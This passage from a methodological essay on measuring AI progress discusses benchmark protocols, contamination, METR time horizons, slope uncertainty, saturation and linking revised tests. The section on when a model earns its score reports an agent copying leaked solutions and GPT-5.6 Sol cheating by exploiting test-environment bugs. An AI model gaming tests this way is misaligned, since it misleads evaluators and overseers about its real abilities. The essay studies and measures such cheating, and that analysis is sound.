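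Feedback between attempts also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit its answer added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the tester told it whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a person can run the code to see if it works, but much less so for open-ended expert questions, because a user who could confirm the answer would have little need for the model.

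McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models under the same protocol and at matched compute budgets across a wide range. This takes more resources than producing a single score for each model, but the resulting curves show whether the newer model is ahead at every budget or only at large ones.

### Choosing which results to publish

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It gave every model the same type of agent harness and a budget of 500,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million on two other agent benchmarks, and it weighted different kinds of token differently. CAISI also used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of the company's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

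CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and budget. This matters more for judging how good any one model is than for comparing models. It could still affect comparisons if a bigger budget would have helped some models more than others, as McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks.

CAISI fixed its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the results. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three public mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

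If a model is better at some tasks than others, its developer can make it look newer by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every reported score is accurate. A trend line drawn from developers' announcements would then track what each model does best, which may differ from model to model.

A related problem is selective submission, where a developer tests many variants of a model on one benchmark and publishes only the best score. Suppose every variant has a true score of 60%, and luck moves each result by a standard deviation of 3 points. If the luck is independent and normally distributed, the best score will average 64.6% with ten variants and 66.7% with 50. A company that tests ten variants one year and 50 the next would, on average, report a gain of about 2 points without improving its models.

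The real variants may differ in quality, in which case picking the best is ordinary product development. But the winning score reflects both quality and luck. To separate them, the developer can retest the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it, and publish that score along with the number of variants. METR's separate practice tasks serve a similar purpose, since a harness that was merely lucky in practice gets no advantage in the real test.

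### Leaked answers

The private tests in CAISI's suite also guard against contamination, where test questions or answers reach a model before the test, usually through its training data. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions on a test without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to 20% of them. It will get the memorised 20% right, plus half of the remaining 80%, for a score of 60%. If its predecessor was equally able but had seen none of the answers, the chart will show a gain of 10 points.

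Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple formula for how this wears out a benchmark:

usefulness of a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z runs from 0 for an unexposed question to 1 for a completely exposed one. The function φ peaks when difficulty and capability are equal. A question is therefore most useful for comparing the best models when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them and has not been exposed.

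Esposito and Zhang's model is theoretical and not based on an experiment. They expect easy questions to leak more than hard ones because specialists' questions circulate less widely. But release notes apparently helped GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that hard tasks can leak too.

The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. Whoever runs the model still receives the questions, so when METR tests open-weight models, it looks for a hosting company that will keep no data. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed questions or repeat the test. Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions secret but publish the procedures for writing, checking and replacing them.

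Testers can also write new questions after the model's training cutoff. This works only if the developer reports the cutoff date accurately, and only until the next model, whose training data may include the questions. If every generation of models needs new questions, the scores no longer form one continuous series unless someone links the scores from different versions of the test.

A third option is to write a parallel version of the test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and to give models both versions. A lower score on the new version suggests contamination, but the new questions may simply be harder. An older model that can't have seen either version provides a check. Suppose that the suspect model scores 80% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, while the older model scores 50% and 45%. The new version seems to be about 5 points harder, which leaves about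 10 of the suspect model's 15 points for contamination to explain. (The 5 points are only a rough correction, since extra difficulty may affect strong and weak models differently.)

DeepSeek V4's weaker results on private tests are consistent with contamination but don't prove it, because the private tests also cover different skills from the public ones and CAISI did not write parallel versions.

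Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measured how much a leak can raise a score, though in their cases the answers were available during the test rather than in the training data. One constructed test required a program to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others. The order of the variables happened to give away part of the answer, and using it raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 out of 1.

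Shao and colleagues also examined Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems on which agents could find the papers containing the solutions. Runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. They report 0.447 as the effect of removing access to the answers. This is exactly the difference between the two averages, so they may have sorted existing runs rather than repeated the test with the papers blocked. Runs that found the paper could also differ from the rest in other ways, such as persistence. The first experiment is smaller and more artificial, but it isolates the effect of the leak better.

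### When a model earns its score

Under Shao and colleagues' criterion, a score supports a claim about an ability only if the test makes that ability necessary for success. They start from this rather than from whether the agent misbehaved, because a score can be misleading even when no rules were broken. For example, an agent may be allowed to look up a published solution, but its score is then poor evidence that it could have solved the problem itself.

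Few tests of agents can guarantee this, so Shao and colleagues also audit each run. They check whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but never uses them, its score is still valid. In their audit, one grader gave full marks to an empty submission, which makes the score invalid even though the agent didn't seek a shortcut.

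Their criterion and audit together suggest that, in trend data, a score should count as earned by the claimed ability if the test offered no other way to earn it, or if the run's records show that no shortcut affected the score.

Applying this rule requires complete logs and a lot of reading. Shao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the records of 2,385 runs. It found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, but in none of the runs on five other benchmarks. Some groups of runs included only those that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't apply to whole benchmarks. On 53 hand-labelled runs, the judge missed nine of the 38 that copied a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 that had derived the answer.

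Even when testers know which runs are tainted, they have to decide what to do with them. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard agent harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

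| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

When a model cheats, we don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption. An estimate based on honest attempts would probably fall between 11.3 hours and the top figure, a range of at least 24-fold, or about 4.6 doublings. At the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured, 207 days per doubling, that is more than two and a half years of progress.

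Discarding the tainted runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so it was not a neutral compromise. Even before that, only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. With so few results at the long end, small changes can move the fitted curve a long way, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, some reviewers look for more by hand, and several people check the flagged runs before changing any scores. This rule is reasonable for a long series because METR can apply it to every model and it never credits a model for work it didn't do. However, it underestimates models that cheat on tasks they could have solved. If newer models cheat more, the underestimate grows and the trend looks flatter than it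 should. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should keep the wording fixed and publish the rate of cheating with the score.

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible basis for a safety judgement, but the conclusion can't be used to measure the trend because it partly relies on the trend. On a chart of time horizons, Sol would be better shown as a bar from 11 to over 270 hours than as a point.

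## How long a series must run and how many models and tasks it needs

Even carefully measured scores can give a trend too rough to use if the series is short, the models are few, or hardly any tasks are hard enough for the newest systems. A fixed minimum time span, such as three years of data, would not suit every claim about the rate of AI progress, because the span needed depends on the claim, and a long series can hide the change people are looking for.

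### The error in a fitted slope

Put time horizons on a chart where each step up is a doubling, and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. Individual models land above or below the line, and the standard deviation of these misses is the residual scatter. If n models have independent misses and their dates are spread evenly over T years, then:

standard error of the slope ≈ scatter × √12 / (T × √n)

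The √12 is there because dates spread evenly over a span T have a standard deviation of T/√12. The error is inversely proportional to the span and to the square root of the number of models, so tripling the span reduces the error as much as testing nine times as many models.

An invented series of 12 models has a true doubling time of four months, or three doublings a year, and a scatter of a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 doublings. This scatter is realistic because, according to METR's January note, the error bars on a horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. With 12 models, √12 and √n cancel, so the standard error over one year is 0.585 doublings a year. A 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96, because there are few points.

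| Span | Standard error (doublings a year) | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.585 | 2.8 to 7.1 months |
| 2 years | 0.293 | 3.3 to 5.1 months |
| 3 years | 0.195 | 3.5 to 4.7 months |

One year of data is more than enough to show that horizons are growing, since the estimated slope would be five standard errors above zero, but it can't establish whether they double every four months or every six.

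No fixed number of years suits both claims. A sensible rule would start from the smallest difference in slope that matters to the claim, then account for the scatter and the number of models. With the 12 models above, a series must run for about one year before an interval centred on a four-month doubling time excludes a seven-month one, and about 2.2 years before it excludes a five-month one. These are minimums, because at those lengths chance would leave the interval including the longer doubling time about half of the time.

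Detecting acceleration takes far more data than estimating a single slope. If an analyst cuts a series in half and compares the two slopes, each slope has a standard error 2.8 times that of the slope for the whole series, because each half has half the span and half the models. The standard error of the difference between them is four times that of the whole-series slope. In the three-year example, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 1.8 doublings a year either way. If doubling times fell from seven months to four, a change of 1.3 doublings a year, the analyst would usually miss it.

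The formula covers only independent errors. Adding more models won't help if the test consistently misjudges the length of its long tasks.

### When a long series hides a change

A longer series gives a more precise estimate of the average growth rate, but growth may not have matched that average in any actual period. In January 2026, METR published doubling times measured from three start dates. The yearly growth in the last column is calculated from those doubling times.

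| Start of series | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

(METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected these measurements, and the 2019 series uses scores from its older task suite for models before 2023.)

Forecasts depend heavily on which row is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, so reaching a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would require five more doublings. That would take 2.7 years at the slowest of the three rates and 1.2 years at the fastest.

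A narrow interval around a doubling time doesn't show that progress was steady. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits one line to METR's 80% time horizons for 32 models from 2019 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. The interval measures how precisely the data determine the best straight line, and it could be just as narrow if progress had been slow for four years and fast for two.

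METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024. The latter is based on at most ten record-setting models. If ten models spread over a year and a half had the same scatter as in the invented example, the interval would be roughly 72 to 116 days. That excludes both of the longer doubling times, so independent noise alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration.

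The scale might explain some of it. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, from about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Models therefore crossed the flat stretch early in both recent windows, which would make growth look fast there even if the underlying pace of improvement hadn't changed.

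Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more direct test. It used data on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a finite date. Others included a line with one automatically chosen bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured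 how well it predicted later ones, then added one observation to the early group and repeated this.

On three of the four measures, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a bend.

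These results are good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence for any particular new rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure. Epoch AI checked how stable its rankings were by dropping observations and seeing whether a different curve then predicted best, but it describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. It also warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose answers are hard to check.

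### Why the start date should come first

An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the most striking one will mistake noise for acceleration. If the doubling time stays at four months for three separate years, with 12 models in each year and the same scatter as before, the steepest of the three fitted slopes will average about 3.5 doublings a year (a doubling time of 3.4 months), even though the true rate is three doublings in every year.

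The first and last models also have the most influence on a slope. In the one-year example, halving the first model's horizon raises the fitted slope from 3 to about 3.4 doublings a year, while halving one in the middle barely changes it. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, checks for this by recalculating the trend with each model left out in turn. Leaving out GPT-3.5, an early model, lengthens the doubling time substantially, though the error bars widen enough to include the original estimate. Any series that starts with one old model should include this test.

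Sudden jumps make the choice of dates matter even more. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the price per token of AI services, adjusted for model capability. Prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but February and September 2025 account for half of the change in the index, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Someone who looked only at the 2026 data would conclude that the decline had stopped, while someone who looked only at 2025 would expect prices to fall much faster than 40% a year.

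It is safest to choose the start date for a reason unrelated to the shape of the curve, such as the launch of the benchmark, and to write it down before fitting anything. Epoch AI made one of its choices this way, deciding beforehand to judge predictions mainly at a distance of six months. Its division between reasoning and other models also has a basis outside the scores. But anyone working in 2026 already knew roughly when scores had jumped, so the fairest test of the two-line account is how well it predicts the scores of models released after April.

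According to Infobae, METR's study of Anthropic compares the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If October was chosen because the curve seemed to change there, an uncertainty interval that ignores the search for a break will be too narrow. If a series needs a chosen start date, it should at least include the slopes for several possible dates, as METR's January series did.

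### Which models enter the series

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that scored higher than every earlier one. This suits claims about the best available AI but is a poor basis for claims about typical models. Luck can also affect the slope, because a model can set a record by getting a lucky score rather than by being better.

The effect grows with the number of models tested, as it does when a developer publishes the best of many variants. Suppose AI ability doesn't change for a year while the number of models tested rises from two to 20. With a scatter of a factor of 1.5, the record horizon would rise by about 70% through luck alone. A real trend over several years would be much larger than this, but the effect might be enough to invalidate a claim about the past six months.

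Using every release creates the opposite problem. If companies release more small, cheap models each year, these will lower the recent end of the trend line even if the best models keep improving at the same rate.

Epoch AI tested its conclusions on four versions of its data. The first included only record-setting models, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The other two were daily series made from the record-setters. One held the best score level until the next record, and the other drew a line between records, which prevents a busy release schedule from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions, so the evidence for acceleration does not depend on counting only record-setters.

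Missing models are harder to correct for. In January METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, and 11 of those 14 were record-setters. It left out some models because they were far from the frontier and unlikely to affect the trend, and others because they were no longer available. As of its May update, METR had no time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If any of these would have set a record, the chart shows that improvement later than it happened.

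Including unreleased models can also change the trend a series shows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI), argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. In his view, adding the company's internal models rules out that reading. Internal models are evidence of what Anthropic can build, but a series that includes them needs to date every model at the same stage, such as internal completion or public release. If it dates older models by release and the newest by completion, it will show a burst of progress at the end because the newest models skip the usual wait before release.

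Rates from different organisations are also hard to compare. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the organisation, the version of the index and the start date all differ, so comparing the two rates can't establish whether progress sped up.

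### Systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon

Supporting a claim that more computing power produces longer time horizons requires a compute estimate and a time horizon for the same model. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both. The audit had compute estimates for 43 systems and horizons for 26, so seven is the smallest possible overlap. If the two kinds of data had been distributed at random, about 18 would have had both.

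The seven models are also an unusual group, because all of them are closed but have compute estimates. A trend line fitted to them might not apply to open-weight models, or even to the many closed models whose developers keep the compute secret.

Seven models are also too few to establish the shape of the relationship between compute and time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates in its main analysis that slower growth in compute would delay AI reaching a one-week time horizon by two years. The delay becomes seven years when the calculation allows for diminishing returns to compute. Compute also grew over the same years that methods improved, and seven models are too few to separate their effects.

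### Enough tasks near the frontier

The total number of tasks in a benchmark can be misleading. If a model already solves nearly every five-minute task, testing it on another 50 adds almost no information. Its time horizon depends mainly on tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

Critics of METR's original suite pointed out that only 14 of its roughly 170 tasks took people one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. With so few tasks in that range, a handful of results could change an estimate substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

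A rough calculation gives an idea of the noise. If a model solves half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. On a curve where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about what METR finds, 13 points is worth nearly a factor of two in the horizon. With five tasks, it is a factor of about three. Running each task more times reduces the luck in individual runs, but it doesn't make up for having so few kinds of task. (The full METR fit also uses the shorter and longer tasks, so it does somewhat better than this.)

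In METR's January note, a researcher who worked on the original study accepts much of the criticism. He says the team prioritised the quality of tasks over their number, which was adequate at first but was becoming a problem as models improved. He still defends the long-run slope, arguing that over a range from seconds to hours, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That is a good defence of the trend from 2019 to 2025, but it doesn't support claims about what happened within 2025, when most of the evidence came from the few longer tasks.

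METR's January expansion added more long tasks, but within weeks the best models were becoming too capable for even these to measure well. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. An interval this wide supports Lee's conclusion that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact.

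Claims about reliable performance need even more tasks. A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and the method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

Long tasks are slow to build. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says METR must create much longer ones because most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could write enough similar software tasks to keep measuring true horizons through the end of 2026.

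### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models stuck at 20% may all need the same breakthrough, after which the benchmark could become useful again.

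Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the differences among the top five scores are within the noise, and near 0 when the scores are well separated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it for 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

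The exact share depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 86%, this rule gives an index of 0.86, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 400 questions gives 0.05, which they class as low. When they tested other settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than half remained in the same one of five categories. The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so by itself it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

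The link between a benchmark's age and saturation makes it harder to maintain a long series. Keeping test questions private did not noticeably delay saturation in the same study, although that comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks curated by experts did last longer.

A benchmark meant to track progress for years needs a wide range of difficulty from the start. If horizons double every four months, they grow 512-fold in three years. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, which would cover a little over four years of growth at that pace. In practice they would last less time, because estimating a model's horizon requires some failures on tasks longer than the horizon as well as successes on shorter ones.

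### Plotting "at least 16 hours"

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours". Only a handful of METR's tasks are that long, so the data can't be used to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from a much longer one.

Plotting the bound as an ordinary point at 16 hours can create a false slowdown. Suppose four models are released four months apart with true horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the test can't measure beyond 16. The chart would show 4, 8, 16 and 16, and a fitted line would give a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 4. Leaving out the last model avoids the false plateau, but routinely dropping models that score too high will also bias the trend downwards when scores are noisy.

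The better method is censored regression, a standard technique for values known only to lie beyond a limit. For an ordinary score, the fit uses the probability of getting a value right there. For Mythos Preview, it would use the probability of getting any value above 16 hours. With the scatter from the earlier example, that probability depends on where a proposed trend line stands on the model's date:

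| Horizon predicted by the trend line | Chance of a result above 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 96% |
| 64 hours | nearly 100% |

The Mythos result is therefore strong evidence against slow trends, but it helps little in choosing between fast ones. It is good evidence that a model had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks by the spring of 2026. A chart should show it as a lower bound, at 16 hours with an arrow pointing up.

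METR has since looked for other ways to test the strongest models. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran capability tests on five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. One task was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular AI research competition. Five tasks can inform that judgement, but they are too few to place the model precisely on a trend.

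According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. The update also covers work that depends more on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, where METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Like a perfect score, a count of zero can hide improvement, because models could be getting much closer to a useful design without the count changing. METR would need partial marks, or some successes, to measure a rate of improvement on that task.

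## Linking scores when a test is revised or replaced

Ho and colleagues estimate that most AI benchmarks stay useful for a few years or even a few months before the best models' scores cluster near the maximum. Developers also fix tests that are still in use, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. A series that covers five years of progress will therefore nearly always combine scores from different tests or from different versions of one test.

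Plotting the old test's scores up to the changeover and the new test's scores after it can create a jump or a dip that has nothing to do with AI capabilities. If one model scores 80% on the old test and a later model scores 50% on a harder new one, most readers will notice that something is wrong. They are less likely to notice when both tests report time horizons in hours and the new one gives every model a horizon 30% longer. To link two tests, someone has to give both to the same models and use the pairs of scores to work out how to convert one scale to the other.

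### A straight-line link

Costa uses the simplest kind of link:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score)

The analyst chooses the function g, which might take the logarithm of time horizons or leave percentages unchanged. With base-2 logarithms, each one-unit increase on the scale is a doubling of the horizon.

If b = 1, the new test shifts every model's score by the same number of steps and the doubling time stays the same. For example, halving all of METR's human task times would give a = −1 and b = 1. A researcher estimates in METR's January note on the method's limits that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and says that consistency was most important.

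If b is not 1, the gaps between models change size. With b = 1.5, two models that were two doublings apart on the old test are three doublings apart on the new one. Their release dates haven't changed, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by b.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including 26 that got a new human completion time. By subtraction, 102 of the original 170 tasks carried over unchanged, and they make up less than half of the new suite of 228.

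METR's January comparison gives old and new 50% horizons for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

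Costa fitted a link to seven models measured on both versions and got a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. For example, the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured on the old scale would become 207/1.206, or about 172 days, with a range of 149 to 203 days based on the slope's confidence interval. The conversion also assumes that the link holds for models older than GPT-4, none of which METR ran on the new suite.

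Costa's slope of 1.206 may combine the effect of the new tasks with the effect of a correction to METR's data. He took the data from METR's live measurements page on 12 August 2026, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake in March. Fitting the same kind of line to the January values in the table gives a slope of about 1.26 and a doubling time of 164 days. The correction lowered the strongest models' horizons the most, so Costa would get a smaller slope if he paired corrected new values with uncorrected old ones.

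The stretching across the seven pairs comes from a wider gap between GPT-4 and the 2025 models. Horizons fell for both versions of GPT-4 and rose for all five 2025 models. A line fitted to the 2025 models alone has a slope of 1.03, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. For those models, the revision looks like a plain shift that raised horizons by about 23% on average, although five models are too few to rule out a stretch. The link is therefore much more important for comparing progress since 2023 across the two versions of the test than for comparing only 2025 models.

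METR's trend lines fit this pattern. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old version to 131 on the new one, a ratio of 1.26. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this does not show that the revision made no difference over the long run. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it carried over their old values, and both lines start from the same three points. Near the other end, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 moved by only 11%.

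METR labels this series as a hybrid because it joins old and new scores without linking them. If the January link held for the earliest models too, an old horizon of three seconds would become about half a second, and the long-run doubling time would be shorter. Applying the link to those models would be a bold extrapolation, because three seconds is about a hundredth of the shortest old horizon in the table.

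METR changed its testing software at the same time, from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran both ways had nearly the same horizons. From these runs, METR concluded that most of the revision's effect came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

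### When the slope depends on the scale

Costa's second link joins two different tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Six models had scores on both. The slope depended on how he expressed the scores:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (logarithm of the odds) | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

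Whether a new test appears to widen the gap between two models can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose a weaker model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, while a stronger model scores 90% and 69%. The gap in percentage points nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. Measured in odds, it hardly changes, because the stronger model's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the weaker model's on the old test (9 versus 4) and about 2.23 times on the new one (2.23 versus 1). Analysts using the same four scores could therefore disagree about whether the new test makes progress look nearly twice as fast.

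Costa considers logit and probit natural choices for scores bounded between 0% and 100%, but he doesn't think either is uniquely correct. He also treats the comparison as a stress test rather than a proper link. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

### Anchor panels

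The logit slope for MMLU has an interval of 0.793 to 1.159, so the new scale could be compressed by a fifth or stretched by a sixth without this being detectable from the comparison. Costa calculates that the slope would have to depart from b = 1 by about 25% for each of his two links to have an 80% chance of detecting it. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure would require 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. In January, METR had only 14 models on its new suite.

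Those estimates assume that the extra models would have the same spread of scores as the existing ones. Builders could need fewer models if they planned an anchor panel, a set of models chosen in advance to be tested on both versions. Doubling the spread of the anchors' scores would halve the error in the fitted slope, the same improvement as testing four times as many models. METR's seven pairs have a large gap in the middle, with no model between 8.5 and 56 minutes on the old scale. Including models from several developers would also make it less likely that one company's strengths distort the link.

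Once developers retire a model, nobody outside the company can retest it, so Costa recommends a standing panel of open-weight models, which anyone can keep and run again. The update log lists several that METR measured in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Costa's record, which takes its horizons from version 1.1, has none for open-weight models. If open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, they will not be enough, because linking scores also requires anchors at the top of the range.

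Questions that appear in both versions of a test can also be used to link their scores. A trend calculated from only METR's 102 unchanged tasks would not depend on the added or edited tasks, but it would be less precise, especially for strong models.

Costa uses ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact. The old scores contain random error, which usually makes a fitted slope too shallow, and a larger panel wouldn't correct this. He says he would prefer a method that allows for error in both versions.

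### Correcting the method

On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty term from its curve-fitting. The penalty was based on β², where β is the steepness of a model's curve. Regularisation penalties like this are a common way to discourage extreme estimates, but this one made all the curves slightly too shallow.

A shallower curve raises the estimated horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. If a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 8 hours when the slope, β, is 1. When β is 0.8, the curve falls to 50% more slowly, and the horizon is 11.3 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of eight-minute tasks, the same change in β lowers the horizon from 2 minutes to 1.4. By flattening the curve, the penalty therefore exaggerated the distance between early and recent models.

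According to METR's March note, removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

If METR had applied the correction only to models it tested after 3 March, those models would have appeared up to a fifth weaker than comparable ones from February, and the chart would have shown a false slowdown. A correction to the method therefore has to cover the whole series. The old values should stay public, with their dates, because earlier papers and forecasts rely on them. METR's measurements page keeps the version 1.0 series alongside the current one and records the correction in its log.

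Even that page still contains an outdated figure. One FAQ answer gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, in line with the 138 minutes from version 1.0, but version 1.1 put it at 214 minutes in January. Every quoted horizon should include its version number and the date it was calculated.

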